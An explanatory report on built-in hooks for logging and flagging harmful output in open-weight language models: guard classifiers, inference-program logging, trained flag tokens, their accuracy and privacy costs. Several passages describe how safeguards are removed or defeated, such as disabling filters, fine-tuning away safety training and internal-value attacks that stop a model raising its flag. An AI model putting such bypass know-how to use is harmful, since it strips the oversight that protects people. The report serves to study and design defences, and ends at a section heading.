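# Built-in hooks for logging and flagging harmful output in open-weight language models

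## How a downloaded model runs and where a hook could sit

An open-weight language model is a model whose developer publishes its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, for anyone to download and run. A hook is any mechanism shipped with a model that logs, flags, marks or blocks the text the model generates. Hooks can work when people leave them in place, but no known hook can stop a person who has the weights on their own machine from removing it.

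Open-weight releases are now routine. Amazon (2026) published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026 and said that open weights put customers "in control of their AI", on their own hardware and with their own data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that nobody can recall weights once they are public. How much control people gain by downloading the weights depends on how a model produces text.

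### From prompt to output

The downloaded files consist mostly of numbers, called weights. They do nothing until a separate piece of software, the inference program, loads them into memory and calculates with them. The program first cuts the prompt into tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for the two open-weight models it documents. The program then uses the prompt and the weights to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, with a higher score meaning that the token is more likely to come next.

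The program then turns the scores into probabilities. The usual formula, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out as part of the whole sequence, is the softmax function with a temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the token "Paris" might have a probability of 0.92 after the words "The capital of France is". The program picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities. It adds that token to the end of the text and repeats the computation until it picks a token that means "stop" or reaches a length limit.

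*The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a paper on copyright, explains that a language model outputs a probability distribution and a separate sampling procedure selects the token. Whoever runs the program chooses that procedure. For example, if there are only three possible tokens, with scores of 4, 2 and 1, their probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the same weights give about 98%, 2% and 0.2%. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) surveys many such methods, which all adjust scores or probabilities during generation. A developer can also put a hook at this stage, such as a watermark that nudges the choice of tokens, but that hook is then part of the program and not the weights.

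### Who runs each step

When a person uses a model on a company's server, the company carries out all of these steps. Its software can copy the user's prompt and the model's response to a disk that the user cannot reach. OpenAI does this by default for all use of its programming interface. Its abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers, and it generally keeps them for up to 30 days. Customers must apply to be exempt from the logs, and OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw the exemption for particular models. Exempt customers are still subject to automated checks. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that looks for patterns of misuse across a customer's related requests and alerts OpenAI staff without showing them the underlying text. OpenAI can set these terms because every request goes through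 its systems.

A holder is anyone who has a copy of the weights and runs it on a machine they control. On that machine, the same steps run under the holder's control. A common program for this is llama.cpp, which Georgi Gerganov began in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA models locally. According to *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), it underpins desktop tools such as Ollama and LM Studio. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) counted 200 inference programs and services as of January 2026. Of these, 121 were programs that people host themselves, and all but one of those were open-source, so anyone can read and change their code. Amazon's download page for Ergo has instructions for more than one such program.

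Inference programs often keep logs, and *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) lists monitors and loggers among their usual components. The logs serve whoever operates the program, and on a private machine that person is also the user. A developer can publish an inference program with logging built in, but it cannot make someone who has downloaded the model use that program or keep the logs. Only a server operator can keep logs that users cannot switch off, because the logging then happens on a machine the users don't control.

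A holder can also be a company that downloads the weights and serves the model to its own customers. The company can log their use of the model, as OpenAI does with its customers, but the original developer sees those logs only if the company shares them.

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts a model can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, it warned that it could not add protections later or revoke access if determined attackers retrained them, and that some businesses would need to add their own safeguards.

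The choice of program matters even when the holder isn't trying to interfere with a hook. Pape and colleagues ran identical weights with identical settings through different programs, and one model's score on a mathematics test varied by 16.6 percentage points. Its vulnerability to prompts designed to get round its refusals varied by 8.9 points. A hook that depends on fine differences in probability may therefore behave differently from one machine to the next, even if the weights are unchanged.

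### Base models, assistant models and ordinary modifications

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to continue text. The second turns it into an assistant model, which follows instructions and refuses some requests. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models on trillions of tokens of text in the first stage. In the second, it taught them to reason, use tools and decline harmful requests. It also taught them a chat format in which special tokens mark where each message starts and ends.

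A base model has no trained refusals, so it may continue a harmful opening with more harmful text. A habit of refusing or flagging has to come from training, but a log or filter that processes finished text can be used on a model with or without that training.

Most open-weight releases are not open source in the traditional sense, though many people call them that. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that open source traditionally means publishing the code, data and methods as well, whereas many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full code. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used download records from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, to show that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. The distinction makes little practical difference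 for hooks, since the weights alone are enough to run a model and to change it.

Holders change models all the time, mostly for dull reasons, and three kinds of change are especially common:

- Fine-tuning is further training that alters the weights of a finished model, for example to improve its command of a language or of legal documents.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one without further training. In the simplest version, each new weight is the average of the corresponding weights in the parents.
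- Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision so that the model needs less memory. OpenAI stores most weights of its larger gpt-oss model at 4.25 bits each, which brings nearly 117 billion weights down to a file of 60.8 GiB. At 16 bits each they would take about 218 GiB.

OpenAI quantised its models before release, but often somebody else does it afterwards. Longpre and colleagues describe a new layer of intermediaries who quantise, fine-tune and repackage other developers' models. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community, a repackager, had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%. DeepSeek, which trains its own models, came second with 9.6%. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found large family trees of fine-tuned models, in which the chains of descent can be long. Many people who run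 an open-weight model have therefore never handled the developer's original files, and a hook included in those files may have been lost before the model reached them.

### What a hook might do, and where

"Logging and flagging" covers several jobs. A hook might detect that a text is harmful, record the text, or report it to somebody. Reporting is a further step beyond recording because nobody else sees a log on the holder's own disk unless it is sent over a network to someone who can receive it. A hook might also mark the text so that a person who finds it later can tell which model wrote it, or block the text before anyone reads it.

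The weights cannot record or report output on their own, because they are numbers in a calculation that produces only scores for the next token. They cannot open a file or contact a server. Training can make a model refuse, produce a warning, or favour certain words in a detectable pattern. It can also make a model write a request to a reporting tool, but the inference program has to supply the tool and carry out the request. Recording and reporting always need either software running on the holder's machine with the holder's consent, or a machine that belongs to someone else.

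IBM's vLLM Hook, an add-on for the widely used inference program vLLM, is a working example of a hook that an operator wants. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes two modes. In the passive mode, the add-on saves selected internal values of the model for later analysis without changing the text. In the active mode, it alters those values, which changes the text. One passive use scores prompts for signs of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Ko and colleagues contrast this with the more typical use of a second model to inspect inputs and outputs. A configuration file specifies what the add-on watches, and the operator decides whether to install the add-on and the file.

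A hook can sit in five places:

1. In the inference program, which can log or scan text and can mark it while choosing tokens.
2. In a guard model, a separate classifier that runs beside the main model, reads prompts or outputs and labels them safe or harmful.
3. In a trained habit of flagging, where the model learns to emit a special flag token when its own output is harmful.
4. In a weight watermark, a statistical signal in the weights that leaves a trace in ordinary output, which anyone with the secret key can recognise.
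5. In hardware, where a secure chip runs the model only under set conditions, or where a remote server keeps back part of the model.

How closely a hook is tied to the model depends on where it sits. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call filters outside the model "trivial" to disable for users who have access to the model, and they make a similar point about watermarks that depend on a special way of choosing tokens. A trained flagging behavior or a weight watermark is included in every exact copy of the weights, though a flag token has no effect unless the program running the model acts on it. Locking a model to hardware ties the hook to the model more firmly but makes the release less open. Casper and colleagues do not count such a release as open-weight in the traditional sense, because users cannot run the full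 model independently.

### Three kinds of holder

Whether a hook works depends on who has the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort the possible users of a powerful open-weight model by skill and resources, from ordinary users who never touch the weights to actors with as much expertise and computing power as a developer. For judging a hook, though, the model holder's intent matters more than their ability.

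Some people who download a model keep the defaults and run it with whatever came in the package. A guard model or logging routine included in that package can do real good. Tse and colleagues accept that anyone with the weights can bypass such add-ons, but still recommend them because they help prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated actors and give other developers a starting point.

Others modify the model for ordinary reasons and can damage the hook without meaning to. A hospital might fine-tune the model on medical notes, or a hobbyist might quantise it to fit a laptop. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can weaken a model's safety training. A hook's durability is how well it survives changes to the weights.

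The remaining holders want to remove the hook. They may be criminals, or people who dislike having software record what they write. They don't need to be experts, because one skilled person can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards.

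### Measuring detection

Two numbers describe how well a detector performs. The true positive rate is the share of target texts, such as harmful or watermarked ones, that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of all other texts that it wrongly flags. Both are needed, since a detector that flags everything has a true positive rate of 100%. Most detectors produce a score and flag whatever exceeds a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates. Researchers therefore often fix the false positive rate, at 1% for example, and report the true positive rate at that level.

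A detector with a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms when harmful text is rare. Suppose a model writes a million responses, one in a thousand of them harmful, and a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful responses but also flags 9,990 harmless ones, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. That may be tolerable if a flag only adds a line to a private log, but it is much harder to accept if each flag blocks an answer or sends a report about someone to a third party.

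Both rates also apply only to the copy of the model they were measured on. A watermark detector that catches 90% of texts from the released weights may catch far fewer from a fine-tuned copy. If its true positive rate falls to its false positive rate, it does no better than flagging texts at random.

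## Logging code and filter models shipped with the weights

The simplest hooks add software around the weights without changing them. A developer can publish an inference program that logs the model's output, or a guard model that checks it, in the same download as the weights. Neither becomes part of the weights, because of how weight files store a model.

### What a weight file holds

Developers commonly publish weights in formats that store only data. Hugging Face released one such format, safetensors, in 2022, and *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) describes its layout. The file begins with the size of its header, followed by the header itself, which gives the name and data type of each tensor, or block of numbers. The numbers fill the rest of the file. The format doesn't store code or the model's architecture, which is the plan for combining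 the numbers in a calculation, so the inference program has to supply the architecture.

Hugging Face designed safetensors to replace pickle, a format for saving Python objects. A pickle file can contain code that runs when someone loads it, so a stranger's model might install malware. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors* page, loading a safetensors file cannot run code on the user's machine. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI paid for an outside audit to check this. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run arbitrary code, though parts of the format's specification were imprecise.

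A developer could in principle use pickle to ship a logger that starts when the weights load. But this relies on pickle's ability to run code on loading, which is what makes it unsafe, so careful users would have good reason to treat such a file as a threat. Saving the model again in a numbers-only format would also remove the logger.

GGUF, the format that llama.cpp uses, contains slightly more. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes a GGUF file as a header, a block of metadata and the quantised weights. The metadata includes a chat template, which is text that the inference program follows to lay out a conversation for the model. The program applies the template before the model writes anything, so a developer can use the template to shape the input but must use the inference program to log the output.

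### Logging in the inference program

Serving software mostly records how the system is running. According to Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, programs such as vLLM report processor and memory use, errors, system operations, and traces of each request's path through the system. A hook for harmful output would have to add the text and some judgement of it. A useful record would contain the time, the exact model version, the prompt, the response, the filter's category and score, the threshold in force and the action taken. Without the version and the threshold, a reviewer couldn't work out later why the program had flagged one text and passed another.

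The program can also record the intermediate numbers the model computes as it goes from the prompt to the next token. IBM's vLLM Hook, the add-on for vLLM, does this with two components. A worker runs inside vLLM and copies chosen values during the calculation, and an analyzer turns those values into a result, such as a risk score.

Ko and colleagues use this to look for prompt injection. A language model has many attention heads that work in parallel, each computing attention weights that determine how strongly each token draws on the tokens before it. Some heads normally concentrate on the operator's instructions, and a sample configuration for one of IBM's Granite models lists 41 of them. The worker saves the numbers that determine these heads' attention at the last token of the prompt. The analyzer recomputes the attention from those numbers and adds up how much of it falls on the instructions.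 A low total suggests that other text in the prompt has diverted attention from them.

Another of their analyzers is a probe, a small classifier that takes internal values as input. It estimates whether an AI agent's next step follows an instruction that somebody planted in a tool's output, before the agent takes that step. Ko and colleagues don't list detecting harmful output as a use, but a probe for that could run the same way. Yu and colleagues propose something similar, in which an operator monitors internal values as the model writes and stops a malicious exchange before the response is complete.

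Internal values take up far more room than text. For a model with 32 layers that each produce 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, saving all of them for a 1,000-token response would take about 262 MB. The response itself would fit in a few kilobytes. Ko and colleagues therefore advise developers to capture as few values as they can. The slowdown can be small. Yu and colleagues found that their tool, DMI-Lib, slowed vLLM and similar software by 0.4% to 6.8% when processing batches of prompts, and by about 6% on average when serving moderate live traffic. Most of the capture points they tested left the model's output identical to the last bit. A few changed it slightly because they interrupted steps the program would otherwise have merged.

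vLLM Hook can return the captured values in memory along with the response, or save them to disk. Either way they go to whoever operates the program. IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* gives the example of a bank whose assistant names a rival's product in 1% of its answers. The bank's staff would feed the wrong answers to vLLM Hook, find the parts of the model that seem to cause the error, and correct them. The tool works only on open-weight models, since an outsider can't inspect the internal values of a model on another company's server. The bank has every reason to keep such a hook running, because it installed the hook to solve its own problem.

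If a hook is meant to catch misuse, somebody other than the user has to see the record. The record could stay in a file on the same machine, go to a server run by the holder's organisation, or go to the model's developer. Software companies call automatic reports to the developer telemetry. Only telemetry would tell the developer about misuse on a private machine, and it needs a network connection and a program that sends the report. If an open-source inference program sent such reports, somebody could publish a version without the reporting code.

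A downloaded model can run without an internet connection. A reporting hook would then have to store its records until the connection returned, discard them, or stop the model. Stored records would sit on a disk that the model's holder controls. Stopping the model would make it useless on a plane or in a hospital that keeps its network off the internet. DMI-Lib, by Yu and colleagues, offers a similar choice on a single machine. When it captures values faster than the hardware can move them, the operator can have it either pause the model until the backlog clears or leave some requests out of the record.

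### How a guard model reaches a verdict

A complete log is of little use until someone searches it for harmful text. Guard models automate this search, and the inference program can record or block text based on their classifications.

A guard takes as input either a prompt alone or a prompt and the main model's response. It needs the prompt even when it is judging only the response. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) points out that whether "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmful depends on what the user asked for.

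The guard then compares the text with a set of categories. Meta's Llama Guard has 14, from violent crimes to attempts to abuse a tool that runs code. *Llama Guard*, a documentation page by Mozilla.ai, explains that the program places the text in a template that lists these categories. The guard then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories that apply. In a sample on NVIDIA's page for Llama Guard 4, the 2025 version, the guard labels a question about making a bomb "unsafe" and adds the code for indiscriminate weapons.

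Some guards let the user write the categories. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models that take a written policy along with the text, reason about how the policy applies, and give a verdict. A gaming forum could use one to find posts about cheating. Users can easily change the policy because it is part of the input, whereas changing a guard's built-in categories requires retraining.

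Many guards also produce a score. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a small guard from Mistral that answers a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether it promotes violence. The program takes the scores that the guard gives to the tokens "yes" and "no" and converts them into a number between 0 and 1:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

This is the softmax formula from ordinary text generation, limited to two tokens. If "yes" scores 2 and "no" scores 1, s is about 0.73. Shieldstral's threshold is 0.5, so the program would flag the text. Other guards score each category separately. Iris Content Guard, which the company Reflection released in late 2026, produces 14 scores at once and flags a text if any reaches 0.5.

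The choice of threshold depends on which mistakes matter more. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard from Alibaba that uses a threshold of 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses, so it needs stronger evidence to flag what a model has written. Qwen3Guard, also from Alibaba, is simpler to adjust. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), it labels each text safe, controversial or unsafe, and counts controversial texts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

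The last step is acting on the guard's output, which other software must do. Lenin and colleagues suggest that an application warned by HaloGuard can cut off the response, replace the rest of it with something safe, or let it finish and send it to a reviewer. OpenAI likewise lets developers decide whether and how to use gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts. Even an accurate guard therefore has no effect if the inference program doesn't act on its output.

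Most chat programs show a response as the model writes it, so a guard that waits for the end may flag text that the user has already read. HaloGuard 2.0 instead estimates the probability of harm after every token. It raises a flag if that probability reaches 0.975 on a single token or 0.70 on two tokens in a row. The first rule lets it catch very short harmful answers, and the second catches responses that drift into harm. On one high-end processor checking 64 responses at once, this took 0.37 milliseconds per token for each response.

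### How well current guards detect harm

Developers usually summarise a guard's performance as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is another name for the true positive rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A high F1 requires both precision and recall to be high. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026, *Iris Content Guard*) tested several open guards on 4,338 responses, 1,040 of them harmful. They measured each guard at its normal setting, then adjusted its threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the safe responses and counted how many harmful ones it still caught.

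| Guard model | F1 | Safe responses flagged | Harmful responses caught at the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 89.0% | 5.8% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 73.9% | 6.4% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 64.1% | 1.7% | 64.9% |
| Shieldstral 3B | 71.0% | 4.5% | 65.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 67.9% | 10.1% | 35.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 64.7% | 8.6% | 31.0% |

The two gpt-oss-safeguard models do badly at the 5% limit because they reason to a firm verdict, so their scores cluster near 0 or 1. Raising the threshold enough to remove some false flags also removes many correct ones. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

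Reflection made both the test and the winning guard, Iris, which it trained on the test's policy, while Qwen3Guard had to apply its built-in policy. The gaps are much smaller on public tests. On the four public prompt sets that Ovalle and colleagues used, with their original labels, Shieldstral averaged an F1 of 81.9%, slightly above Iris's 81.6%. Lenin and colleagues compiled results for six public sets of English responses, where Qwen3Guard 8B averaged 83.6%, Shieldstral 82.5% and gpt-oss-safeguard 20B 80.9%.

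Llama Guard 4 trailed all of these in the same comparison, at 68.9%. In Meta's tests of it as an output filter, which NVIDIA reproduces, it caught 69% of harmful English text and wrongly flagged 11% of safe text. Across seven other languages, it caught only 43% of harmful text and wrongly flagged 3% of safe text. Iris is meant for English only, and Ovalle and colleagues did not test it on other languages. A guard shipped with a model released worldwide may therefore work much worse for many of the people who download it.

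Tests disagree partly because they define harm differently. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard 8B had an F1 of 91.4% on the Aegis prompt set and 68.9% on ToxicChat, another prompt set. In loose mode, it had 76.0% on Aegis and 82.8% on ToxicChat. Lenin and colleagues examined 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of HaloGuard and found that about two thirds were real mistakes. Wrong labels in the tests contributed to 19%, and policy differences to 18%.

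The same team also found that a guard can get a respectable score without classifying the response. In about 98% of the harmful responses in their first training set, the harm began with the first token. The guard learned to classify the prompt instead, since harmful prompts usually had harmful responses. Given pairs of safe and harmful responses to the same prompt, it sorted only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. A guard with this flaw would fill the log with refusals and other harmless answers to alarming questions. The team trained a second version on such pairs and merged it with the first. Average F1 on the six public tests rose from 72.8% to 83.6%, and false positives fell from 1,465 to 912, but the merged guard still missed 30% of the harmful responses in one of the tests.

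A guard also needs memory and computing time that the holder has to supply. Iris has 28.7 billion weights and needs a data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory. HaloGuard has only 0.8 billion, which is more realistic for a laptop that is already running another model. OpenAI saves computing power on its own services by using small, fast classifiers to select the texts that need a slower check, but safety reasoning has still used as much as 16% of total computing in some recent launches. People with limited hardware may leave a guard out to make the main model run faster.

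### False alarms at scale

The earlier example of a million responses produced 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so about 8% of the flags were right. In general, if h is the share of responses that are harmful, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, then:

precision = hT / (hT + (1 − h)F)

Precision depends heavily on h, which tends to be higher in test sets than in real use. Almost a quarter of the responses in Ovalle and colleagues' test were harmful, and with that mix at least 85% of Iris's flags are correct at the 5% limit. If one response in a thousand is harmful, Iris at the same setting raises 932 correct flags and 49,950 false ones per million responses, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. At Meta's rates for English, Llama Guard 4 would raise 690 correct flags and 109,890 false ones.

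These estimates are probably too pessimistic for everyday use. Ovalle and colleagues deliberately included harmless texts that resemble harmful ones, and a guard should make fewer mistakes on ordinary requests, such as those for recipes or spreadsheet formulas. They advise teams to set the threshold using a sample of their own conversations. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which discusses the same problem in fraud defences, recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates because the true rate is rarely known.

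The false positive rate must be very low for most flags to be correct. If one response in a thousand is harmful and the guard catches 90% of them, it can wrongly flag only about 0.09% of safe responses before false flags outnumber correct ones. An operator can lower the false positive rate by using two guards in turn. If a second guard with the same 90% and 1% rates checked the 10,890 flagged responses in the example, it would keep 810 correct flags and about 100 false ones, so 89% would be correct. The pair would miss 190 harmful responses, compared with 100 for one guard. These figures assume the two guards make independent mistakes, but in practice they would probably make mistakes on many of the same texts.

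False flags also affect some users more than others. Lenin and colleagues give the examples of a nurse who asks about overdose thresholds, a security engineer who needs to understand an attack to fix a weakness, and a historian who writes about chemical attacks in the First World War. They also found that a single word can trigger a false flag, such as "coke" for the drink or "shoot" in a question about photography. If people review the flags, Ovalle and colleagues suggest starting with the highest scores. If each flag blocks an answer, people in medicine and security will be blocked most often and will be tempted to switch the guard off.

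### The Stable Diffusion filter

In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. Anyone could download and run it. The release included a safety filter, separate from the image model's weights, that checked each finished image and withheld those it classified as sexual. People who ran Stable Diffusion on their own machines could disable the filter and keep generating images.

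The filter also had weaknesses when people left it on. Its makers had documented it poorly and obscured how it worked. Later in 2022, Rando, Paleka and colleagues reverse-engineered it in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* and found that it aimed to stop sexual content but ignored violence and gore, and that disturbing images could easily get past it. The secrecy had not stopped determined people, but people who wanted to build a safe product couldn't tell what the filter covered or improve it. Rando and colleagues argued that developers should make the safety measures in future releases fully open and properly documented.

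Developers of many later guard models have followed that advice in part. Reflection, OpenAI and Alibaba publish the weights of the guards described above, and Alibaba and Meta publish their categories of harm. This helps people who want a filter to choose one and correct its faults, but it has not made filters harder to remove. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

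### Surveillance and the store of prompts

Critics consider a hook that sends reports to somebody else to be surveillance, whatever its purpose and even if it works perfectly. Many people run a model on their own machine because they don't want a company to see what they write. If the hook sends reports about them to the model's developer, they lose that privacy, and the developer gains a view into private computers that it would not have with most other software.

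The records would also be unusually sensitive. People ask language models about their health, their legal troubles and their employers' secrets. A guard would select the most sensitive of these conversations, since its categories typically include self-harm and sexual content. Someone who asked about suicide might end up on a list for seeking help. Anyone who stole the records would find the most damaging material already sorted by subject, and a court or government might demand them. At the error rates in the earlier example, most of the reports would concern harmless text.

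Whoever writes the categories also decides what the hook reports. Qwen3Guard has a category for politically sensitive topics, which covers deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events and public figures. A filter using that category might block some legitimate political argument, and a hook that sent reports to the authorities could expose the person who wrote it. Open-weight models also move freely between countries, so a user's machine could apply another country's definition of forbidden speech.

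Defenders of logging can reply that the log need not leave the machine. A parent, school or small business could keep it there and decide who reads it, without sending anything to the developer. The program could also leave out the text and record, for example, only the time, category and score. A stolen log would then be less harmful, but a reviewer could no longer tell whether a flag was correct. An operator who needs to check flags has to keep at least some of the text, and can limit the risk by encrypting it and deleting it soon afterward.

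Consent addresses more of the objection. If the hook stays off until the user turns it on, and the download page explains what it records and where it sends the records, whoever turns it on knows what it logs. But when a company turns on logging, it consents for its staff and customers, who may never have heard of the hook. They also need to be told about it and to have some influence over how long the company keeps their words.

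Some organisations have their own reason to leave the hook in place. They want an audit trail for their own protection, and they keep the records on their own systems. A bank or hospital may have to show later what its assistant told a customer or patient, and a record of flagged conversations helps it find faults. Reflection designed Iris for teams that review logged conversations. Lenin and colleagues use one set of written policies for both their prompt guard and their response guard, so an operator can compare the two verdicts on a conversation and investigate when they disagree.

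These replies all depend on the holder agreeing to keep the log. They answer most of the privacy objection, but they also mean that logging won't catch people who use a model to do harm, since those people would never agree to report themselves.

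## Models trained to flag their own harmful output

A guard model is a separate file, and anyone who runs the main model can leave it out. A developer can instead train the main model to flag harmful text itself, so every exact copy of the weights has this behavior. The flag is usually a special token, like the ones that mark where a chat message starts and ends.

An early example is Self-Guard (Wang and colleagues, 2023), which trains a model in two stages to end each response with a tag labelling it harmful or harmless. In 2024, Jain and colleagues instead put a token at the start of the response to show whether the model was about to refuse or answer. The user may have read the whole response before a tag at the end appears, while a token at the start comes before there is any response to judge. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens* (2025),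 Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues trained models to produce a flag token at any point in a harmful response.

### How the training works

Many models include reserved special tokens that nobody uses, and Xhonneux and colleagues made one of these the flag. They fine-tuned each model on harmful prompts with harmful responses, and on harmless prompts with harmless responses. In each harmful response, they inserted the flag at a random position, usually near the start.

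Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour. Here the loss has three parts:

L = 3 × L_flag + 1 × D_after + 8 × D_harmless

The first part, L_flag, is a cross-entropy term that teaches the model to produce the flag during harmful text:

L_flag = − Σⱼ log p(flag | prompt, response before position j)

The sum runs over the positions in the harmful response up to i. The quantity −log p is about 6.9 when the flag has a probability of 0.001 and about 0.7 when it has a probability of 0.5, so training reduces the loss by making the flag more likely at each of these positions. For two of their three models, the researchers skipped the opening tokens of the response. A model that learns to raise the flag right after the prompt is mostly classifying the prompt, and tends to flag its own refusals too.

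The other two parts use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σₜ P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t))

The sum runs over all tokens t, and the result is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the original model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.04.

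D_after compares the trained model's predictions after the flag with the original model's predictions for the same text without it. Keeping this term small makes the response continue as if the flag weren't there. D_harmless penalises any difference between the two models' predictions on harmless conversations, including a rise in the flag's probability. It has the largest multiplier because most of what a model writes should not change.

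Training a model to refuse is more disruptive than training it to flag harm, because refusal replaces an entire harmful answer with different text. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that this can damage the model's other abilities, whereas their method changes a single token. The flag doesn't depend on the model choosing a safe answer, so it can also work after a refusal has failed. A model that can write in a rare language may also be able to recognise harm in that language, which a small separate guard model might miss.

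### Reading the flag's probability

The inference program computes a probability for every token before it picks one, so it can check the flag's probability at each step, even when it picks a different token. If the flag has a probability of 0.001 at every step of a 200-token response, a program that samples at random would produce the flag in only about 18% of responses, and one that always picks the most probable token would never produce it. A program that checks the flag's probability can raise an alarm at the first token.

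Xhonneux and colleagues used this method with a threshold of 0.001 for two of their models and 0.01 for the third. Such low thresholds can work because the flag's probability in harmless text is normally far below them. In one conversation they tracked, the probability stayed low while the model answered questions about a climate law, then rose sharply when the user asked for something dangerous. They also describe adding a fixed amount to the flag's score instead, so that the program samples it more often.

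An operator has to set the threshold separately for each model, using conversations already known to be harmful or harmless. Long responses make this harder, because a single token above the threshold flags the whole response. If each token in a harmless response had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing the threshold, about 5% of 500-token responses would be flagged by mistake.

The program should read the probability before it applies the temperature, since a low temperature shrinks small probabilities further. The operator may also need to set the threshold again after quantising the model or switching to another inference program.

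### Test results

The three models were Llama 3.2, Phi-3.5 and a Mistral model, all open-weight assistants with roughly 3 to 7 billion weights. The researchers trained them on harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, with 32 harmful responses to each request, and on 5,000 ordinary instructions. They then tested the models on 159 new harmful prompts and 159 harmless ones. Forty of the harmless prompts had wording similar to the harmful ones.

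A defence counted as successful if the model refused or the flag's probability passed the threshold. The scores therefore include refusals that the models had already learned, so the flag's own contribution is the improvement over the original model.

The method worked almost perfectly on all three models against attacks that use features a hosted service might offer, such as asking for many answers to the same prompt. The models' scores on tests of general knowledge and science barely changed. Detection also kept working in conversations of up to about 2,000 tokens, although each training example had only one prompt and one response.

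The results were weaker against attacks that need access to the model's internal values. Llama still raised the flag under one such attack, which suppressed refusals, but the attack succeeded against Mistral and Phi. Another kind of attack drew coherent harmful answers from Mistral. Xhonneux and colleagues included these attacks to find the method's limits and did not expect it to withstand them.

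The set of 159 harmless prompts is too small to show how the flag would perform at scale. Even if a model flagged none of them, its actual false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 1.9%. If one response in a thousand is harmful, that rate would produce about 19,000 false flags per million responses, compared with at most 1,000 correct ones.

In another experiment, Xhonneux and colleagues considered companies that let customers fine-tune a hosted model. They stored the flag training as a LoRA module, a small set of weight changes that a developer can add to a model. They fine-tuned Llama on about 100 harmful examples, as a malicious customer might, and then added the module. This restored much of the detection, though catching more harmful output also meant more false alarms. A version trained to put the flag only at the start of a response did much worse.

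The module did little damage to useful fine-tuning. A copy of Llama fine-tuned on school mathematics scored 61.0% on a mathematics test without the module, 62.2% with it added once and 59.4% with it added twice. But this defence relies on the company making the last change to the weights, and anyone who downloads a model can make further changes.

A newer design detects harm with extra weights instead of a token. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) attaches a small classifier to a model with 0.6 billion weights. The classifier shares most of the model's calculations and scores the response at every token, without changing the text. With a threshold that flagged at most 5% of safe responses in a calibration set, it caught 83.6% of 813 unsafe responses. A separate guard the same size as the model caught 84.7%, but it increased the time per token by 86%, compared with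 3.5% for the classifier. Anyone with a copy of the model can leave out the extra weights, just as they can leave out a separate guard.

### From a flag to an action

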